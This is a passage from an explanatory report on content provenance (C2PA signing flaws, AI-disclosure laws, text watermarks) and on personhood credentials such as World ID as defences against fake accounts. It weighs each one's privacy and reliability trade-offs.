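Organisations that use the tools have a separate duty to visibly disclose deepfakes and any generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns clients that an invisible watermark from the AI company doesn't satisfy this duty. The European Commission published a code of practice on both duties on June 10. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency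 Code of Practice* (2026) notes that the code is voluntary, although the law behind it is binding.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers images, video and audio but not text. A later law, AB 853, delayed its start to August 2, 2026 and added duties for other companies. Generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users must now put a hidden disclosure in what their systems produce, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows a recognised standard, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and recorders sold in California must let users add a provenance record.

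The platform rule comes closest to what Gmail did for email, because it makes the receiving companies act. It requires platforms to display records, which could fix much of what the Washington Post found. But it doesn't require them to refuse files without records, so it puts little pressure on anyone who prefers to post unsigned pictures. Young and colleagues also worry that platforms may comply by displaying ordinary photo metadata, which anyone can edit, alongside signed records. They add that the law asks for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which nobody yet knows how to make.

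More such laws are likely. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counts 71 new laws and policies on false or harmful online information in 2025, up from 11 in 2016. Earlier measures more often banned false statements, but since 2023 governments have increasingly regulated platforms and provenance.

### Would anyone notice the label?

Extended validation certificates were an earlier test of whether people notice an indicator of who is behind a web page. From 2007, a company could buy one after an issuer checked its legal identity. Browsers then displayed the company's name, often in green, beside the web address. Users were supposed to become suspicious if a page that looked like their bank's didn't show the bank's name.

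Collin Jackson and colleagues tested this in 2007 by asking 27 people to tell real banking and shopping pages from fake ones. Seeing the company name didn't help them. In 2019 Christopher Thompson and colleagues at Google reported a much larger experiment in which they removed the name for some Chrome users during normal browsing. Most measures of behaviour, including whether people entered passwords or card details, didn't change.

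The name could also mislead the few users who noticed it. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an extended validation certificate for it. Browsers then displayed the same name for his site as they might for the payments company Stripe, which is registered in Delaware. The certificate was accurate, but users couldn't tell which Stripe it referred to.

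Apple's Safari stopped showing company names in 2018, and in 2019 Chrome and Firefox moved them into a panel that users had to click to open. Google found in 2021 that only 11% of people in a study knew precisely what the padlock meant, and Chrome replaced it two years later. Encryption itself spread widely, because browsers checked certificates automatically and showed users a full-page warning when something was wrong.

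This is a problem for a record that certifies a genuine photograph, since viewers would have to notice when it was missing. A visible "AI-generated" label requires less of them. The Washington Post mentions research by Dilrukshi Gamage and Arosha Bandara which found that such labels do inform people that content is fake. But a label that viewers must click to see, like YouTube's in the Post's test, is about as easy to miss as the company names were after browsers moved them.

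### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

Provenance checks are only as reliable as the devices that sign the files. On August 27, 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera, mainly for news organisations and creators whose work needed a high level of trust. Within about a week, a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that the camera would sign a picture it hadn't taken. Its multiple-exposure mode combines several frames into one, and he used an unsigned file from the memory card as one of the frames. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a later version of the trick that produced a signed, exact copy of an AI-generated image.

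Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service. It later emailed registered users and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. The suspension stopped more people from installing certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's online service.

Revoking the camera's certificate didn't solve the problem either, because revocation works only if verification tools check for it, and C2PA's rules make that check optional. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. When they checked one of Horshack's forgeries afterwards, Adobe's tool still reported a valid signature, while another tool, Verifieddit, reported an invalid one, and neither mentioned the revocation.

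Email handles a stolen key more simply. The domain's owner deletes the public key from the DNS, and receiving servers soon stop accepting signatures made with the stolen key, without any extra steps. Mail servers also check a message within seconds of its arrival, whereas people may want to check a photograph years later. By then its certificate may have expired, or the maker may have revoked it over a problem that began after the picture was taken. A checker needs a reliable signing date to tell whether the signature was valid when it was made.

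Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the date on a signed picture without the tools detecting the change. An image from an Arizona government trial passed the checks in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file hadn't changed. They also altered the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The phone leaves the location out of the signed hash so that users can remove it for privacy, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning.

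They conclude that C2PA is promising but not ready for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. One of them, Neal Krawetz, has designed a competing system that looks up keys in the DNS, as DKIM does, so he has an interest in the outcome. But the forged dates and locations are specific faults that others can reproduce. The coalition adopted some of the group's suggestions in version 2.3 of the standard (January 2026) but none in version 2.4 (April 2026). It has also certified products since 2025 and, more recently, graded how securely they sign. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the certification rests largely on what companies report about themselves.

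### Signing the most important material first

Supporters of provenance records argue for starting with material that people will later need to prove genuine, such as news footage, election notices and evidence of a crime, and don't need every everyday photograph to have a record. Ferrara argues that high-stakes decisions need records an auditor can follow, because a detector gives only a probability.

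Detectors are also falling behind image generators. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 detectors on images from ten generators. The best available detector was 99.5% accurate on generators from 2022 and 76% accurate on those from 2026. The paper also tried to certify real photographs by showing that no generator could closely reproduce them. A generator from 2022 failed to reproduce 1,116 of 3,000 Reddit images, but generators from 2024 failed on only 55 to 79. As generators improve, it will become harder to authenticate a photograph after a dispute begins, but a signature made when the camera took the picture doesn't get weaker.

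Professional fact-checkers already have trouble telling whether AI produced a piece of content. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, reviewed 112 articles by the British charity Full Fact about content that AI may have produced. Only 33 stated without qualification that AI was involved.

High-stakes material also suits signing because fewer parties handle it. A newspaper can tell its photographers which cameras to use, receive their files directly, check for revoked certificates and keep the originals. An insurer can do the same with its inspectors' photographs. These arrangements resemble the one between Gmail and PayPal. The receiver knows the signer and can set stricter rules than C2PA does, which avoids many of the weaknesses that Golaszewski and colleagues describe. The newspaper's readers still benefit only if they trust the newspaper.

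### Privacy, cost and the trust list

A provenance record that helps a newspaper can endanger someone filming soldiers from a window. C2PA doesn't require the photographer's name or location, but a camera that reuses one certificate could allow all its pictures to be linked. Google avoids this on the Pixel 10 by using a new certificate for each picture. Checking for revoked certificates can also leak information. Under the method C2PA allows, the checking tool sends the issuer a query about a particular certificate, so the issuer may learn that somebody is examining a picture signed with it. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer tools to download the complete list of revoked certificates, which doesn't reveal which one they are checking.

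Signed records may also harm people who can't sign. Young and colleagues expect that as records become common, viewers may grow more sceptical of pictures without them. They mention citizens who film human rights abuses and have no suitable device. In the flood example, the people who couldn't sign were the 45 genuine photographers under suspicion. Building signing into phones helps, but a new Pixel is expensive in most of the world, and a software update can't give an older phone a secure signing chip.

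Small software makers worry more than photographers about who controls the trust list. Anyone who owns a domain can publish a DKIM key and start signing mail. The maker of a camera app must get its product through the coalition's programme and obtain a certificate from an approved issuer before C2PA tools will recognise its records. Large technology companies dominate the committee that runs the coalition. Some such list is hard to avoid, because without one anyone could issue a certificate in Nikon's name. Browsers rely on similar lists. But if the big platforms use only the coalition's list, a small developer whom the coalition turns down has no other way to get those platforms to recognise its records.

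### Why plain text is harder

A forum comment has nowhere to store a signed record. PDF and Office files do, but a paragraph copied out of one loses the record. AI companies have therefore turned to watermarks encoded in the choice of words.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of SynthID. A language model often has several suitable next words, such as "overcast" and "grey" for a cold day, and normally uses a random number to pick one. The watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding words. Readers see nothing unusual, but somebody with the key can test whether the word choices match it.

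A watermark test can give a clear result for an essay but not for a two-sentence forum reply, because a longer text contains more choices to check. As a simplified example, suppose each choice has a 50% chance of fitting the key in ordinary text and a 70% chance in watermarked text. A watermarked comment with 20 such choices would typically have 14 that fit, but about 6% of human comments of that length would have at least as many by luck. With 200 choices, a watermarked text would typically have 140 that fit, and fewer than one human text in 100 million would have at least that many.

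A model has fewer choices when it writes facts or code, so that text holds less of the watermark. Rewriting every word removes it. A company's key also can't be used to identify text from another company's model, and people can run open-weight models without any watermark. T. J. Thomson, a researcher at RMIT University in Australia, told Information Age that checking text will remain "piecemeal" until detectors work across companies. When Anthropic explained its watermark in August 2026, it had not yet released a tool for outsiders to test text, and forum moderators can't check for the watermark without one.

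A watermark is much less likely than an ordinary AI detector to flag someone for writing in a plain or formal style, but it can still mislead people about who did the work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate a release could give it an AI mark. The risk is small for light proofreading, because nearly all the words remain the writer's. But Claude chooses every word in a translation, so a person who writes a careful answer in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English will post a fully watermarked text.

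## Personhood credentials, compared with earlier limits on accounts

A watermark can show that a model chose the words of fifty forum comments, but not whether they came from fifty people who used a translator or from one person with fifty accounts. Personhood credentials address the problem of one person running many accounts. Each credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, without revealing who, and an issuer gives each person only one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) make the case for them in *Personhood credentials*, drawing on research into anonymous credentials that began in the 1980s.

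### From the issuer to the website

Suppose Farah wants to join a forum for tenants that allows one account per person. She first goes to an issuer, which could be a government office, a charity or a company. This one accepts passports, and it checks that hers is genuine and that nobody has already used it to get a credential. Her phone then creates a pair of linked keys, one secret and one public, and sends the issuer only the public one. The issuer adds the public key to a published list of valid keys and separately marks the passport number as used. It doesn't record which key went with which passport, and it has to avoid leaving clues that would link them, such as matching times in the two records.

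When Farah visits the forum, it requires proof that she holds a credential. She could sign a message with her secret key, but the forum would need her public key to check the signature. Every other site she joined would see the same key, so the sites could link her accounts. Her phone instead sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is "I hold the secret key that matches one of the public keys on this list."

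A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. You want to convince him that their colours differ without telling him which is which. He holds one in each hand, swaps them or doesn't behind his back, and shows them to you again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. Farah's phone does something similar with mathematics, and modern methods fit the equivalent of many rounds into one message.

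The forum also needs to know whether Farah already has an account. Her phone therefore computes a code:

code = hash(secret key, name of the site)

The zero-knowledge proof also shows that Farah computed the code from a secret key whose matching public key is on the list. Cryptographers call this code a nullifier. Designers of electronic cash used a similar method to catch people who spent the same coin twice. If Farah applies to the forum again, her phone produces the same code and the forum can refuse her. A dating site has a different name, so it receives a different code.

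Adler and colleagues set two requirements for such a system. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and it must be impossible to link a person's activity on different sites through the credential, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records. The second requirement doesn't stop other kinds of tracking. If Farah gives two sites the same email address, they can still tell she is the same person.

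The requirements conflict when somebody loses a phone. The issuer doesn't know which key on the list is Farah's, so it can't cancel it. If it gives her a new credential anyway, anyone who pretends to have lost a phone can get a second one. The issuer could keep an encrypted record of who holds which key, though that would reduce privacy. It could also make every credential expire after, say, three months, so that nobody keeps a spare for long. But in the simple design above, a new key produces new codes on every site, so someone the forum had banned could return unrecognized after three months unless the system carried over part of the old secret.

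The proposal relied on two things AI systems couldn't do in 2024: turn up in person and break modern cryptography. How secure the cryptography is depends on the algorithm, so an issuer has to be able to replace one that turns out to be weak.

### What a limit per person would have changed

A personhood credential comes close to the single identifier per community that Friedman and Resnick proposed. If cheaters can't get new names, established members have no reason to treat newcomers worse at first. In their model, an honest newcomer then gets a total payoff of 4 over the first four meetings, like everyone else, instead of 2.

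The issuer also acts as the central authority that Douceur showed was necessary to keep out fake identities. Unlike the South Korean websites that had to keep people's names and registration numbers, the forum stores only a code, which would be of little use to a thief.

Ordinary identity checks still carry the risk seen in Korea, that people's identity data will leak. McConvey's *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale* (2026) reported a breach at a company that scans identity documents. Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) described the push to identify everyone online as "a huge privacy nightmare waiting to happen". With personhood credentials, a person shows a document to one issuer instead of to every website. The document could still leak there, particularly if the issuer hires an outside company to scan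 it.

A limit per person would also make large floods much harder. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments in 2017 on repealing its net neutrality rules, programs submitted nearly 18 million comments. If each credential had allowed only one comment, whoever was responsible would have needed the credentials of nearly 18 million people, about as many as World ID has now verified worldwide. The operation that used Claude to run more than 100 political personas would have needed the credentials of more than 100 people.

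### Lending and selling a credential

A credential doesn't show who is typing. Farah can paste generated answers into the tenants' forum, up to the forum's posting limit. She can also verify an account and hand it to somebody else. If sites let people use a credential without limit, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where workers verify accounts for bots much as others solve CAPTCHAs.

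Prices for rented credentials are much less well documented than prices for phone codes, so the table uses two hypothetical rental prices. The table assumes that a site allows one account per person and later closes half of an operator's 10,000 accounts.

| | Price each | 10,000 accounts | Replacing half | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone codes for X | $0.10 | $1,000 | $500 | A few sellers |
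| Credentials, if rent is low | $1 | $10,000 | $5,000 | 10,000, then 5,000 more |
| Credentials, if rent is high | $30 | $300,000 | $150,000 | 10,000, then 5,000 more |

A government could afford any of these sums. Recruiting people may be harder than paying them, because each new recruit could report the scheme or take the account back. If the site accepts credentials from three issuers and allows one account per credential, a person can supply three accounts, so the operator needs only 3,334 people at the start.

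The rent for a credential could well be low, because the holder risks little. Someone who never uses X loses nothing by renting out the one X account they could have had. A ban there wouldn't follow them to other sites, because those sites can't link the credential's codes. The privacy requirement therefore weakens the deterrent against renting. If a ban followed people everywhere, few would rent out a credential cheaply, but one moderator's mistake could shut someone out of much of the internet.

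In 2023, before World ID's formal launch, traders in China were already offering IDs that people in other countries had registered. The evidence from Idena, a small network that paid its members in cryptocurrency, is more detailed. All its members solved puzzles at the same time, which met one of Douceur's conditions for a system without a central authority. Puja Ohlhaver, Mikhail Nikulin and Paula Berman reported in 2024 that operators got round this by paying people to take part and controlling their accounts. Idena's regular payments made its accounts more tempting to rent than accounts on a tenants' forum would be.

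An issuer can make it harder to lend a credential by checking the holder again. World has designed a check for Zoom video calls that, according to SecurityBrief US, compares the picture taken when the person first registered, a new selfie and the live video. A renter would have to look like the person who registered. Zoom users are already on camera, but people on a text forum often aren't, and many would object to a face check before posting. Adler and colleagues say that some issuers may find short expiry dates easier than repeated checks, because re-checking people without learning more about them is difficult. Expiry also makes renting less convenient, since the renter needs the holder's help each time the credential expires.

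### AI agents with a person's credential

Some lending could be legitimate. Adler and colleagues imagine a marketplace where people's AI agents post advertisements and negotiate prices. Each agent shows that it acts for a credential holder, without revealing who. If an agent cheats a buyer, the marketplace suspends the holder's code, and the holder can't send another agent under a new name.

World now offers a version of this. A release from Eightco (2026), a company that invests in World's cryptocurrency, describes AgentKit, a tool for proving that a verified, unique person operates an agent. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that the software companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on ways to check that a person approved particular actions by an AI system.

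Even with such tools, an agent can pass on a task in ways that are hard to trace. Suppose Farah asks her agent to sell a bicycle for at least $200. It hires a second agent to write the advertisement, the second asks a third to answer buyers, and the third accepts $50. The marketplace can see that a real person started the chain, but it also needs to know what she allowed each agent to do. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found no deployed standard for checking a chain of several delegations, and no country with a liability framework for autonomous agents. It also cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys.

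Delegation also makes a "verified human" badge less informative to other users. A dating site may want people to write their own messages, but someone can verify an account and then let an agent write them. Adler and colleagues suggest watching for signs such as an account that is active at all hours. The site must then go back to detecting machine-like behaviour, which an agent can learn to avoid by staying inactive at night.

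### Credentials from governments

Governments are an obvious choice of issuer because they already keep records meant to give each person one identity. British Columbia issues a similar credential. A private issuer can also build on government documents without the government's help, because the chip in a modern passport holds data signed by the issuing country. A phone can use that signature to prove that its owner has a valid passport without revealing the owner's name. However, people with two nationalities may have two passports, and about 850 million people have no official identification.

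The EU has the most ambitious plan for government-backed digital identity. By December 24, 2026, every member state was supposed to provide a digital identity wallet, a phone app for storing identity cards, driving licences and other documents. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 had done so. In early December, a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, said practically no country would meet the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds that the European Commission was still working out how to certify the wallets.

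The wallet is mainly for proving facts about a known person, such as a qualification, but it could also support a personhood credential. If a very large online platform asks users to authenticate themselves, EU law will require it to accept the wallet from anyone who wants to use it. This requirement could spread the wallet much faster than email authentication, which was adopted voluntarily. The law also forbids putting people who don't use the wallet at a disadvantage.

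It is less certain whether the wallet will meet the privacy requirement. In 2024 a group of cryptographers warned that its technical design relied on ordinary digital signatures, which would let an issuer and a website recognise the same user if they compared records. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups still think the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

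A government issuer could also cheat by creating credentials for people who don't exist and giving them to its own influence operation. These credentials would pass the cryptographic checks. South Korea's intelligence service ran fake Twitter accounts in 2012, so democratic governments aren't above suspicion. A website could stop accepting that country's credentials, but then its real citizens couldn't use theirs there either.

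### Credentials from iris scans

World ID, the largest scheme of this kind, uses iris scans to check whether a person has already registered. To register, a person visits a metal sphere called an Orb, which photographs their irises and turns the pattern into a long code. The system compares this code with those of everyone already registered. World says it splits each code into encrypted fragments and stores them with separate organisations, so that none holds the whole code. The user's phone then proves membership with a zero-knowledge proof and a code for each site, much as Farah's does.

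This method can reach people who have no passport if there is an Orb near them. It had reached about 17.9 million people by April 2026, according to Axios, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. *Gazing Into Sam Altman's Orb Now Proves You're Human on Tinder* puts the figure a year earlier at 12 million. A July 2026 release from Eightco (2026), a supporter of World, counts 39 million people who had joined the network, but only a little over 18 million of them had been to an Orb. The release also reports that people had used more than 475 million World ID proofs in three years, or about 26 for each person an Orb had verified. The total doesn't separate proofs used on ordinary websites from those used to claim World's cryptocurrency.

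World announced in April 2026 that its partners included Docusign, Tinder and Zoom. Tinder gives verified users five free "boosts", which show their profiles to more people, and Zoom users can require others to verify themselves before joining a call. World also has a tool that lets musicians reserve tickets for verified people. The credential suits these uses well because a ticket seller, for example, mainly needs to know that one person isn't posing as many buyers.

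Regulators have objected mainly to how World collected the scans. Many early users signed up to get free cryptocurrency. Kenya suspended registration in August 2023, and in May 2025 its High Court ordered the deletion of the biometric data World had collected there. Spain stopped the scans in March 2024, and Hong Kong did so two months later. In January 2025 Brazil banned payment for scans, reasoning that money could interfere with free consent. Some countries have since lifted their restrictions. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't resolve these objections, because it protects people when they use the credential, and the regulators were concerned about how people got it.

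World's finances could also affect how carefully it checks people. Adler and colleagues warn that a cryptocurrency creates complicated financial ties between an issuer and the people it registers. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reported that World was paying for its expansion by selling its cryptocurrency to investors. An issuer whose investors want growth has a reason to be lenient about duplicates. Sam Altman co-founded both OpenAI and Tools for Humanity, the company that developed World ID. Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, which says it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system.

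Tools for Humanity began laying off staff in June 2026. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that the company had verified less than 2% of the billion people it originally aimed for. The executives in charge of information security and of legal and privacy matters had also left in recent months. Their departures don't show that anyone's data is at risk, but if a company becomes careless with iris scans, people can't change their irises the way they can change a password.

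### Credentials from people who know you

Vouching requires neither a passport nor an iris scan. Applicants to a scheme called Proof of Humanity post a video and need an existing member to vouch for them, and other people can challenge the application. The scheme had about 17,000 members in 2022, while World announced 6 million sign-ups in 2024.

Friends can confirm that Farah exists, but they can't tell whether she already has a credential. Her colleagues might vouch for her under one name and her choir under another. Adler and colleagues suggest adding a biometric check to catch duplicates, but acknowledge that this could defeat the purpose for people who chose vouching to avoid biometrics. Vouching works better in a small community whose members meet, which is why the Linux kernel's developers are considering a credential built on it. A site with a hundred million users would have to trust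 vouches between people it knows nothing about.

### Who gets left out, and who decides

Each method leaves some people out. Refugees may have no valid passport, many people live far from an Orb, and a newcomer to a country may have nobody to vouch for them. Adler and colleagues also say a system would have to manage threats to free expression, the power of issuers and websites, and attacks or mistakes. A hostile government could keep credentials from its critics. If a few platforms decided which issuers to accept, those platforms could determine who gets to speak online, much as the largest email providers set the terms for bulk senders.

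Their main answer is to have several issuers. Someone who distrusts the state could use a charity, and a person whom one issuer rejects could try another. Each issuer would still allow only one credential per person, so nobody could collect many. This works only if websites accept the smaller issuers, and they have good reason to be wary, because one careless issuer could let in any number of fake accounts.

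Another answer is to make credentials optional, but this may not last. Adler and colleagues point out, in discussing AI agents, that if trustworthy parties can easily prove themselves, the ones who don't will start to look suspicious. The same reasoning applies to people, as it does to photographs without provenance records. Once most real members of a forum have verified themselves, readers have good reason to ignore anyone without a credential, including real people who chose not to get one. Opting out may eventually become difficult in some parts of the digital economy (Fortune, 2026).

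Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, agrees that websites need protection against fake accounts but thinks a strict limit of one identity per person is dangerous. In a June 2025 essay, "Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?", he argued that people need several accounts to keep parts of their lives separate. A teacher may want to discuss politics under a name that her pupils' parents don't know. If a site gives her only one account, she has to choose between that name and her own, even though the site never learns who she is.

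He also worried about coercion. At present Farah can deny having an account on the tenants' forum, and an official would struggle to prove otherwise. With a personhood credential, an official who forces her to give up the secret key on her phone can compute her code for that forum and look for it in the forum's records. He can do the same for any other site whose records he can get.

Buterin's ideal is that N identities should cost about N² times as much as one. If one costs $1, three would cost $9 and 10,000 would cost $100 million, so a teacher could afford a second account but a flood of accounts would be ruinously expensive. Having several issuers helps approach this ideal, because people get the easiest credential first and each additional one takes more trouble. But a broker who rents one easy credential from each of 10,000 people avoids the rising price. Buterin therefore leaves the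 rental problem largely unsolved, though his argument for letting people have more than one account still stands. He warned that the benefit of having several issuers would disappear if one came close to registering everyone, since websites could then accept only that one.

There is little research on what users want. Ayae Ide and Tanusree Sharma interviewed 23 people in the United States and the EU for a study published in 2025. Participants suggested regular biometric checks, credentials that expire and government supervision of issuers. These measures would make lending credentials harder, but many privacy campaigners object to biometric checks and government supervision. The study is too small to show how common the participants' views are, and none of the participants stood to lose a real account.

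Personhood credentials would also make moderators' mistakes more serious. In the earlier example of a forum with an unusually good AI detector, the moderators falsely accused 190 authors. Today, someone banned by mistake can open another account. With a strict limit per person, those 190 people could return only if the moderators accepted their appeals. A forum could reduce the harm by limiting flagged members to one post a day for a month instead of banning them. A wrongly accused member could still take part, and a spammer with one credential could do little. But an operator with 10,000 rented credentials could still post 10,000 times a day.
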